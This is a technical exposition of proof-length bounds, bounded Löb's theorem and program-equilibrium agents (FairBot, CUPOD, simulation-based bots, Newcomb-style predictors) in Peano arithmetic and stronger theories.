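Critch's theorem requires a single proof of □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) that covers every k. Santos shows that a proof for one value of k is not enough for k-step provability whenever PA can decide it.

If PA is consistent, then for any fixed k the sentence 0 = S0 has no k-step proof, and PA can prove this by carrying out the decision procedure. PA therefore proves "if 0 = S0 has a k-step proof, then 0 = S0", because the condition is false. If Löb's theorem held for a fixed budget, PA would also prove 0 = S0. Santos uses a self-referring sentence, but a plain contradiction is enough. The same argument applies to a fixed budget of k symbols.

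For each fixed k, standard PA proves "if φ has a k-line proof, then φ" for every sentence φ. The argument uses Parikh's bound on connectives, as does the argument for Kreisel's conjecture in PA*, and it doesn't need to assume that k-step provability is decidable. Since PA proves this implication even when φ is false, a predictor learns nothing about φ from the fact that PA proves it.

Critch's theorem avoids this problem because k is a variable. For 0 = S0, the hypothesis would be "for every k, if 0 = S0 has a proof of at most k symbols, then 0 = S0". This is equivalent to the consistency of PA, which PA can't prove.

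### Counting steps in Critch's proof

Does FairBot also cooperate with its copy if its budget counts steps? The following analysis doesn't come from a published source. It counts lines and tests the moves of Critch's proof one by one:

| Move | Cost in symbols | Cost in lines |
|---|---|---|
| Construct ψ(k) and prove the equivalence | fixed | fixed |
| Pass from a general proof of length N to a particular k | 2N + lg k + constant | N + 2 |
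| Combine proofs of lengths a and b | a + b + constant | a + b + 1 |
| Prove that a sentence has a proof of length a | E(a) | no obvious bound in terms of a |

Most of the proof gets easier. Naming a large number takes no extra proof steps, so g(k) no longer has to grow and could be a large constant.

The problem is in the last row. The obvious way to prove that a sentence has an a-line proof is to write down the code of such a proof and check it symbol by symbol. The number of lines this takes depends on the size of the formulas, which a doesn't limit. Sometimes there is a shortcut. For example, PA can prove with a single proof that S^n 0 + 0 = S^n 0 has a three-line proof for every n, then apply this to any particular n in two more lines. But short proofs don't always follow such a simple pattern. For the formulas in Buss's theorem about LK, no computable function of n bounds the size of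 the k-line proofs, or the number of lines needed to check them symbol by symbol.

If k-step provability is decidable, Santos's computable bound on symbols also limits the computation needed for checking. But that bound depends on the target as well as k, and could be far larger than the agent's budget.

One can avoid the problem by continuing to count symbols inside the argument. Let p(k) now be "FairBot with a budget of k lines cooperates with its copy". A proof of at most k symbols has at most k lines. So if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, it has a proof within the agents' budget, and both cooperate. S can prove this for every k, which gives the hypothesis of Critch's original theorem with f(k) = k. Therefore p(k) is true for all large k. ∎

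Two FairBots that count lines therefore also cooperate when their budgets exceed some threshold, provided that their proof system satisfies Critch's conditions. This holds for the ideal rule and for open-ended searches, which halt here because a proof exists. By the same argument, two CUPODs that count lines both defect. These results don't require k-step provability to be decidable, so a predictor can know the outcome of these games even in a proof system where no general prediction method exists.

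### Montagna's problem

By Löb's theorem, φ is provable whenever the conditional "if φ is provable, then φ" is provable, but the theorem doesn't establish that their proofs are equally long. The logician Franco Montagna asked whether φ has a k-step proof in PA whenever the conditional does. If so, a predictor could sometimes predict the agent from a proof of the conditional, without looking for a proof of φ itself.

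Santos, who counts rule applications, shows that the answer is no for some axiomatisations of PA. Suppose every formula of the form A(t) → ∃x. A(x) is an axiom, and let φ be the sentence "some sentence is provable". Taking t to be the code of φ, "if φ is provable, then some sentence is provable" is an axiom, so its proof takes zero steps. But φ is not an axiom, so its proof takes at least one step.

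Another of Santos's examples replaces the schema A → (B → A) with A → (B → B) and adds a schema for swapping two assumptions. Santos used an automated theorem prover to confirm that the new schemas yield the same theorems as the old ones. If φ is 0 = 0 → 0 = 0, then "if φ is provable, then φ" is an axiom, as an instance of A → (B → B), but φ is not an axiom.

His counterexamples involve budgets of only zero or one step, so they don't show how large the gap can become.

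Santos also proves that, for some sentence φ and budget k, "φ is provable" has a proof of at most k symbols but φ itself has no proof that short. The same holds for steps if PA can decide k-step provability. So a predictor who finds a short proof that the target is provable can't conclude that the agent will find a proof of the target.

### Agents with unlimited search

Many of these difficulties disappear if the agents have unlimited time and memory. Barasz and colleagues' finite-time algorithm handles this case, and according to Critch and colleagues, it is fast enough to run tournaments between dozens of agents.

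The algorithm uses provability logic, a modal logic in which □ stands for "is provable". It applies to agents whose actions depend on each other only through proof searches. It evaluates both agents at a series of levels, starting from 0:

1. At level 0, every search succeeds.
2. At each higher level, a search succeeds if its target is true at all lower levels.
3. When the pattern stops changing, the current actions are the real outcome, assuming that PA proves only true sentences.

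A search that fails at one level also fails at every higher level, so each search can change its result only once. If the agents have s searches between them, the pattern settles by level s.

The table shows three games, with the action of the first agent on the left:

| Level | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against CUPOD | CUPOD against CIMCIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, C | C, D | D, C |
| 1 | C, C | D, C | C, D |
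| 2 | C, C | D, C | C, D |

In the second game, both searches succeed at level 0, so FairBot cooperates and CUPOD defects. Both searches fail at level 1 because their targets, "CUPOD cooperates" and "FairBot defects", are false at level 0. FairBot therefore defects and CUPOD cooperates at level 1 and every level after it.

The first two results agree with those for bounded agents with large k, but the third determines the outcome of a game that is still unsolved for bounded agents. An agent that searches in PA without a limit can never prove that another agent's unlimited search fails, because this would imply that PA is consistent. An agent with a budget of k symbols only has to prove that there is no proof up to a certain length. PA can always prove this, but it is not known whether the proof fits within the budget. A predictor therefore can't assume that results for unlimited agents also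 hold for bounded ones.

### Predicting by simulation

An agent can also predict its opponent by running the opponent's program. If both agents do this without a safeguard, each simulation starts another, and neither agent ever acts.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from εGroundedFairBot, an earlier program by Oesterheld. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, one of the simulated copies eventually cooperates without starting another simulation. The copy simulating it then cooperates too, and so on up the chain, so both players cooperate. If ε is 1%, a run takes 99 simulations on average, and about one run in 150 takes 500 or more.

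A predictor can be sure, without searching for a proof, that these two programs will cooperate. But εGroundedFairBot also cooperates with probability ε against a program that always defects, so that program can occasionally exploit it, though it can't exploit FairBot_k.

Cooper and colleagues consider simulation more practical than proof search because it works on programs that are hard to interpret. If the opponent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its output, and FairBot_k would then defect by default. But simulation has no advantage against an opponent that does an enormous proof search, since simulating the opponent means repeating that search.

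The simple method fails with three players because each program has to simulate two others. Each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so for ε = 1%, the number of simulations nearly doubles at every level.

Cooper and colleagues solve this with a sequence of random numbers that all players share. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If that count is T, the program simulates the others with shortened versions of the sequence, so that their counts are smaller. No chain of simulations can then be longer than T, and the programs halt with probability 1. They can also track who defected first and punish that player. Without shared randomness, simulation-based programs can't achieve every outcome that programs comparing each other's source code can.

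## Predicting an agent that can reason about its predictor

An agent that can work out what its predictor expects can do the opposite. Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* used this to argue that some human choices are unpredictable even in principle. Scriven imagined a person who wants above all to make the prediction false, and who repeats the predictor's calculation and then chooses the other option. Reversing the prediction at the last moment doesn't help the predictor, because the person repeats the reversal too.

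### What the diagonal argument assumes

Logicians call this a diagonal argument. Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, compares it to Turing's proof about halting, in which a program asks a supposed universal predictor about itself and does the opposite. The argument makes several assumptions:

- The agent knows the predictor's method and all the data the predictor uses.
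- Neither of them makes mistakes.
- The predictor finishes its calculation and commits to an answer.
- The agent obtains that answer before it has to act.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, point out that the last two assumptions may be incompatible. The predictor has to calculate what the agent will do, and the agent's calculation includes the predictor's. How much time each needs therefore depends on how much the other has, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to think that any pair of time limits would let both finish.

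Suppose an agent runs the predictor's program for up to 1,000 steps. If it gets a prediction, it does the opposite, and otherwise it defects. A predictor that answers after 900 steps is always wrong. But a predictor that runs the agent to the end needs more than 1,000 steps, because the agent's run includes 1,000 steps of the predictor's own program. The agent therefore gets no prediction and defects, and the predictor correctly predicts this.

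For every predictor with a time limit, some agent has enough time to refute it, but this doesn't imply that one agent can defeat every predictor. Every agent with a time limit can also be predicted by some predictor that has enough time. If the agent and the predictor both have no time limit and each waits for the other, neither finishes.

A predictor with little computing power can also avoid this problem by keeping its answer private. If the agent in the example has never seen the predictor's program, the agent can't run it, so it defects. Given this fact, the predictor can predict the defection without calculating anything.

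A proof-searching agent can use the diagonal argument to make its predictor wrong without running the predictor. Suppose the agent cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the predictor outputs "defects" for it, and defects otherwise. If the predictor outputs "cooperates", the statement to be proved is false, so a sound proof system has no proof of it and the agent defects. If the predictor quickly outputs "defects", a record of its run proves the statement within k symbols, so the agent cooperates.

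Exhaustive search still predicts this agent correctly. If the target had a proof of at most k symbols, the search would find it and return "cooperates", which would make the target false. So there is no such proof, the search returns "defects", and the agent defects. The target is then true, but a record of the search through about 16^k strings far exceeds the agent's budget.

### A sentence with no proof within the budget

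One can construct a true sentence of this kind without mentioning a predictor. For a budget k, let γ_k be a sentence equivalent to

"γ_k has no proof within budget k."

Gödel's original sentence is the same but without the budget. Suppose an algorithm decides which sentences have a proof within the budget, and read γ_k as "the algorithm answers no for γ_k". If the proof system is consistent, γ_k is true and provable, but only beyond the budget:

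1. Suppose γ_k had a proof within the budget. The algorithm would answer yes, and the system could prove this by recording the algorithm's run. But γ_k states that the algorithm answers no, so the system would be inconsistent.
2. So γ_k has no proof within the budget, which makes it true.
3. The algorithm therefore answers no, and a record of this run is a proof of γ_k. By step 2, that proof exceeds the budget. ∎

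Santos proves a version in which the budget may depend on the sentence. For any computable limit on the code number of a proof, some theorem has no proof within that limit, so letting the agent's budget grow with its target doesn't remove the problem.

For a budget of k lines in standard PA, the argument works even without a decision algorithm. As the previous section explained, PA proves "if φ has a k-line proof, then φ" for every sentence φ. The sentence γ_k states that γ_k has no k-line proof. PA therefore proves that if γ_k had a k-line proof, it would also have no k-line proof. This is a contradiction, so PA proves that γ_k has no k-line proof, and thus proves γ_k.

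This isn't true of every axiomatisation. In the artificial system described earlier, where every theorem of PA has a proof with the same small number of steps, γ_k has no proof of any length once k reaches that number.

The program from the previous section that cooperates if it proves that it defects, and otherwise defects, is γ_k written as an agent. The sentence it tries to prove, "I defect", is true exactly when its search fails. The argument that the program defects works for every k, whether the budget counts symbols or lines. This argument assumes only that the system is sound, so a predictor can rely on it even if k-step provability is undecidable.

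### Knowing that a proof exists

The previous section mentioned that "φ is provable" can have a proof within a budget k when φ itself does not. Santos's Corollary 4.3.1 gives conditions under which a theory has such a sentence φ and budget k. Let T be a theory that extends PA, has a recursively enumerable set of axioms and proves only true sentences. The unit can be steps or symbols. The conditions are:

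- There is a formula L(φ, k) that is true exactly when φ has a proof within budget k. T can express both L and its negation as claims that some computation halts.
- For every sentence φ, T proves that φ is provable if and only if L(φ, k) holds for some k.

PA meets both conditions when the budget counts symbols. When it counts steps, the first condition requires k-step provability to be decidable, so the corollary doesn't yet apply to PA with the usual axioms.

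The proof uses a sentence φ equivalent to "for some budget, 'φ is provable' has a proof within it and φ does not":

1. Suppose that "φ is provable" has a proof. If φ had none, then any budget large enough for the proof of "φ is provable" would make φ true. But if φ is true, T can prove it by checking one such budget. So φ has a proof after all.
2. T can carry out this argument itself. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that φ is provable.
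3. Since T proves only true sentences, φ has a proof and is true. So there is a budget of the kind it describes. ∎

A predictor with the same theory and budget as the agent can prove that the target is provable even when the agent takes its default action. To predict the non-default action, the predictor must prove the stronger claim that the target has a proof of at most k steps or symbols.

The gap can be enormous. Buss reports that Parikh showed in 1971 that a proof of A can be longer than a proof of "A is provable" by any primitive recursive amount. Pudlák gives examples that count symbols. Let the target be "0 = S0 has no proof of at most 2^n symbols". A short argument shows that PA proves it:

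- If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including the target.
- If PA is consistent, it can prove the target by checking every candidate proof of up to 2^n symbols.

The argument is the same for every n, so its length grows only with the number of digits in n. But any proof of the target itself has at least 2^(δn) symbols for some fixed δ > 0. If δ were 0.1 and n were 1,000, the agent would need a budget of at least 10^30 symbols.

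### The cost of proving that a search finds nothing

The default action is simplest to predict for an agent that searches for a proof of 0 = S0 with a budget of n symbols. The agent takes its default action if no proof of 0 = S0 has at most n symbols. The claim that no such proof exists is called a finite consistency statement. By the bounds of Friedman and Pudlák from the previous section, the shortest proof of this statement in the agent's own system has length at least n^ε and at most a polynomial in n.

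The lower bound comes from the bounded Gödel sentence. If γ_n had a proof of n symbols, the system could prove that it did, and this would contradict γ_n. The resulting proof of a contradiction would have at most g(n) symbols, where g is a polynomial. The system can therefore prove

"if no contradiction has a proof of at most g(n) symbols, then γ_n"

and this takes only about a power of log n symbols. But γ_n itself needs more than n symbols, so almost all of them must go into proving the condition. If g(n) were n^3, for example, it would take at least about 1,000 symbols to prove that no contradiction has a proof of up to a billion symbols.

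For the upper bound, the obvious proof checks every string and is exponentially long. Pudlák's proof is much shorter:

1. Define truth for formulas whose connectives and quantifiers are nested at most n deep.
2. Prove that the axioms of this depth are true and that the rules lead from true formulas to true formulas.
3. Prove that every formula in a proof of size 0 is true, then do the same for size 1, and so on up to n.
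4. Since 0 = S0 is not true, none of these proofs ends in it.

Each part takes polynomially many symbols. The method works for PA and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. For certain theories with finitely many axioms, Pudlák reports an improved upper bound proportional to n. If the proof system also has a rule for naming objects already proved to exist, the lower bound rises to n/(log n)^2, up to a constant factor.

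An overseer doesn't have to use proof steps on this, because anyone who finds proofs in PA convincing presumably already accepts that PA is consistent, as *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, a message to a logic mailing list, points out. The number of steps matters when an agent has to prove within its own budget that another agent's search fails, as FairBot_k does against CupodTrollBot.

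Predicting the other agent may take more proof steps if it searches in a stronger theory. Logicians conjecture that if a theory T proves that S is consistent, then S has no polynomial-length proofs of T's finite consistency statements. *Polynomial Consistency Proofs*, a mailing list post, describes the question as wide open. But PA does have polynomial-length proofs of these statements for at least one stronger theory, PA plus "slow consistency", which is a weakened statement of PA's consistency that PA can't prove.

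### How a stronger theory shortens proofs

Adding the consistency of PA as an axiom makes these proofs much shorter. A single general proof then covers every finite consistency statement, and each particular n adds only about log n symbols. The same axiom also allows every sentence γ_k to be proved in a fixed number of lines, although PA alone needs more than k lines for γ_k. A predictor who uses the axiom can therefore prove that the γ_k agent defects, and the proof takes far fewer lines than the agent's budget.

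Theorems about such savings are called speed-up theorems. Gödel announced the first in 1936. He claimed that some theorems provable in arithmetic of one order have drastically shorter proofs in arithmetic of the next. First-order arithmetic quantifies over numbers, second-order arithmetic also quantifies over sets of numbers, and so on. Cavagnetto, in *Speed-up theorem and Kreisel's Conjecture*, notes that Gödel gave no proof.

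Parikh proved in *Some results on the length of proofs* that a stronger theory can prove some statements in far fewer lines than a weaker one. Second-order PA* proves that first-order PA* is consistent, so it can prove "no contradiction has a proof of at most n lines" within a fixed number of lines for every n. First-order PA* can't prove all these statements within any fixed number of lines, because by Kreisel's conjecture, which holds for PA*, it would then prove its own consistency.

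This argument isn't available for arithmetic with + and · as function symbols, where Kreisel's conjecture is open. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof of Gödel's claim for that case. The result holds for arithmetic of every order and again measures proof length in lines. Buss gives two proofs, one that uses self-referring sentences and one that doesn't.

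For symbols, Pudlák presents a theorem of Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski. Let ψ be any sentence that PA can't prove. Then no computable function f guarantees that every theorem of PA with an n-symbol proof in PA + ψ has a proof of at most f(n) symbols in PA. Suppose there were such an f:

1. For any sentence θ, "ψ or θ" follows immediately from the axiom ψ. PA + ψ therefore proves it in n symbols, for some n that one can compute from θ.
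2. If PA + ¬ψ proves θ, then PA alone proves "ψ or θ". By assumption, it has a proof of at most f(n) symbols.
3. Searching all PA proofs up to that length would therefore decide whether PA + ¬ψ proves θ. But PA + ¬ψ is consistent, and provability is undecidable in every consistent extension of PA. ∎

A predictor may find a 5,000-symbol proof of the target in PA + ψ and know that PA also proves the target. But no computable function of the length of the PA + ψ proof always gives a large enough budget for an agent searching in PA.

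The table shows what each result counts.

| Result | Unit | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Santos's Corollary 4.3.1 | symbols, or steps if its conditions hold | "φ is provable" can fit within a budget when φ does not |
| Friedman and Pudlák | symbols | finite consistency takes between n^ε and polynomially many symbols |
| Parikh | lines | second-order PA* has unbounded speed-up over PA* |
| Buss | lines | each order of arithmetic has unbounded speed-up over the one below |
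| Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski | symbols | a new axiom shortens some proofs by more than any computable function |

Unbounded speed-up means that there are infinitely many theorems that can all be proved within a single budget in the stronger theory, but not in the weaker one. This is possible only when the budget counts lines, because only finitely many sentences have proofs of at most k symbols.

### Agent simulates predictor

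A predictor with stronger axioms can sometimes predict an agent that has far more computing power. The standard example is a version of Newcomb's problem. An open box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only the closed box, and is empty otherwise. The agent can take only the closed box or both boxes.

Gary Drescher described the problem that arises if the agent can simulate the predictor. The agent finds out what is in the closed box and sees that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, whatever that box contains. The predictor can't simulate the agent but can follow this reasoning, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent gets $1,000 and would have done better with less computing power.

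*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works through two formal cases and credits Vladimir Slepnev with a formal model of the problem. The cases use PA and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is sound. The agent looks first for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. As soon as it finds a proof, it takes the corresponding action. If it finds none, it takes both boxes.

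| | Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | all proofs in PA | ZFC proofs up to length N | closed box | $1,000,000 |
| Case 2 | ZFC proofs up to length N | all proofs in PA | both boxes | $1,000 |

In case 1, the agent has less computing power but can prove that the predictor is reliable:

1. ZFC proves that the agent takes only the closed box if and only if PA proves that it does. PA's theorems are true, and PA can record the agent's run because the agent's search is finite. This proof has a length of about log N, so it fits within the agent's budget if N is large.
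2. ZFC therefore also proves that taking only the closed box yields $1,000,000.
3. The agent looks for $1,001,000 first. If it found a proof that taking both boxes yields this sum, it would take both and get only $1,000, so ZFC would have proved something false. If ZFC is sound, there is no such proof.
4. The agent then finds the proof for $1,000,000 and takes the closed box. PA proves this too, so the predictor has filled it.

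In case 2, the agent can work through the predictor's whole search:

1. PA can record the predictor's finite search, so the agent can prove what is in the closed box.
2. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and takes both. If it is empty, the best the agent can prove is that taking both yields $1,000, and it again takes both.
3. ZFC proves all this with a proof of length about log N. The predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

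No program could carry out the agent's searches in case 2 exactly as described, because the search for a proof of $1,001,000 would never end if no such proof existed. The agent must either be an ideal rule or have a cap on its searches that is large enough for the record of the predictor's run. A comment on the post points out that the size of this cap depends on the unit it is counted in. A run of t steps can fill t cells of a machine's tape, so writing out the tape after every step can take about t^2 symbols.

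The agent's extra power in case 2 lets it establish the prediction before acting but doesn't make it unpredictable, since the predictor is right in both cases. Another commenter suggests that taking both boxes may be the right choice in case 2, since PA can't prove that the predictor's theory is consistent, but still finds it worrying that the agent proves only that taking the closed box alone yields nothing.

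### Agents that prevent predictions

An agent may also have reason to keep its own action unpredictable to itself. Suppose it finds one proof about the payoff of each action and then compares the payoffs. If it takes both boxes, the sentence "if I take only the closed box, I get nothing" is true because its condition is false. Nesov points out that an agent that found a proof of this sentence first could take both boxes because of it, and so make it true.

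Nesov's remedy is a bounded diagonal step. Suppose the intended proofs about the two payoffs have length at most L. Before comparing payoffs, the agent searches a little beyond length 2L for proofs about its own action, and if it finds one, it does the opposite of what was proved. If both "the closed box yields $1,000,000" and "the closed box yields nothing" had proofs of length at most L, together they would prove that the agent doesn't take only the closed box. The agent would find this proof and take only the closed box, so the system would have proved something false. In a sound system, the misleading proof must therefore be longer than L. A commenter objected that a longer search changes the agent's program and might also make the intended proofs longer. Nesov replied that L has to be an upper bound that allows for this increase.

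Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* gives an algorithm for predicting agents of this type when they search for proofs in a simple order and know that order. For these agents, the diagonal step is the only way to guarantee the best result.

Nesov also proposes a diagonal step for the agent that can simulate its predictor. During the first part of its search, the agent takes both boxes if it proves that the closed box is full. The predictor fills that box only if it proves that the agent will take it alone. If the agent found its proof, the predictor would have proved something false, which can't happen in a sound system. The agent therefore can't establish early on what the predictor did, but it may still prove that the predictor fills the box if the agent takes only that box.

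Wei Dai objected that an agent which tries all proofs up to a large enough length must eventually reach the one that simulates the predictor. Nesov answered that the agent would act before then. This requires the agent to find its proof about the predictor while its own search is still short enough for the predictor to follow. Nesov listed proving that both the agent and the predictor would succeed as an open problem.
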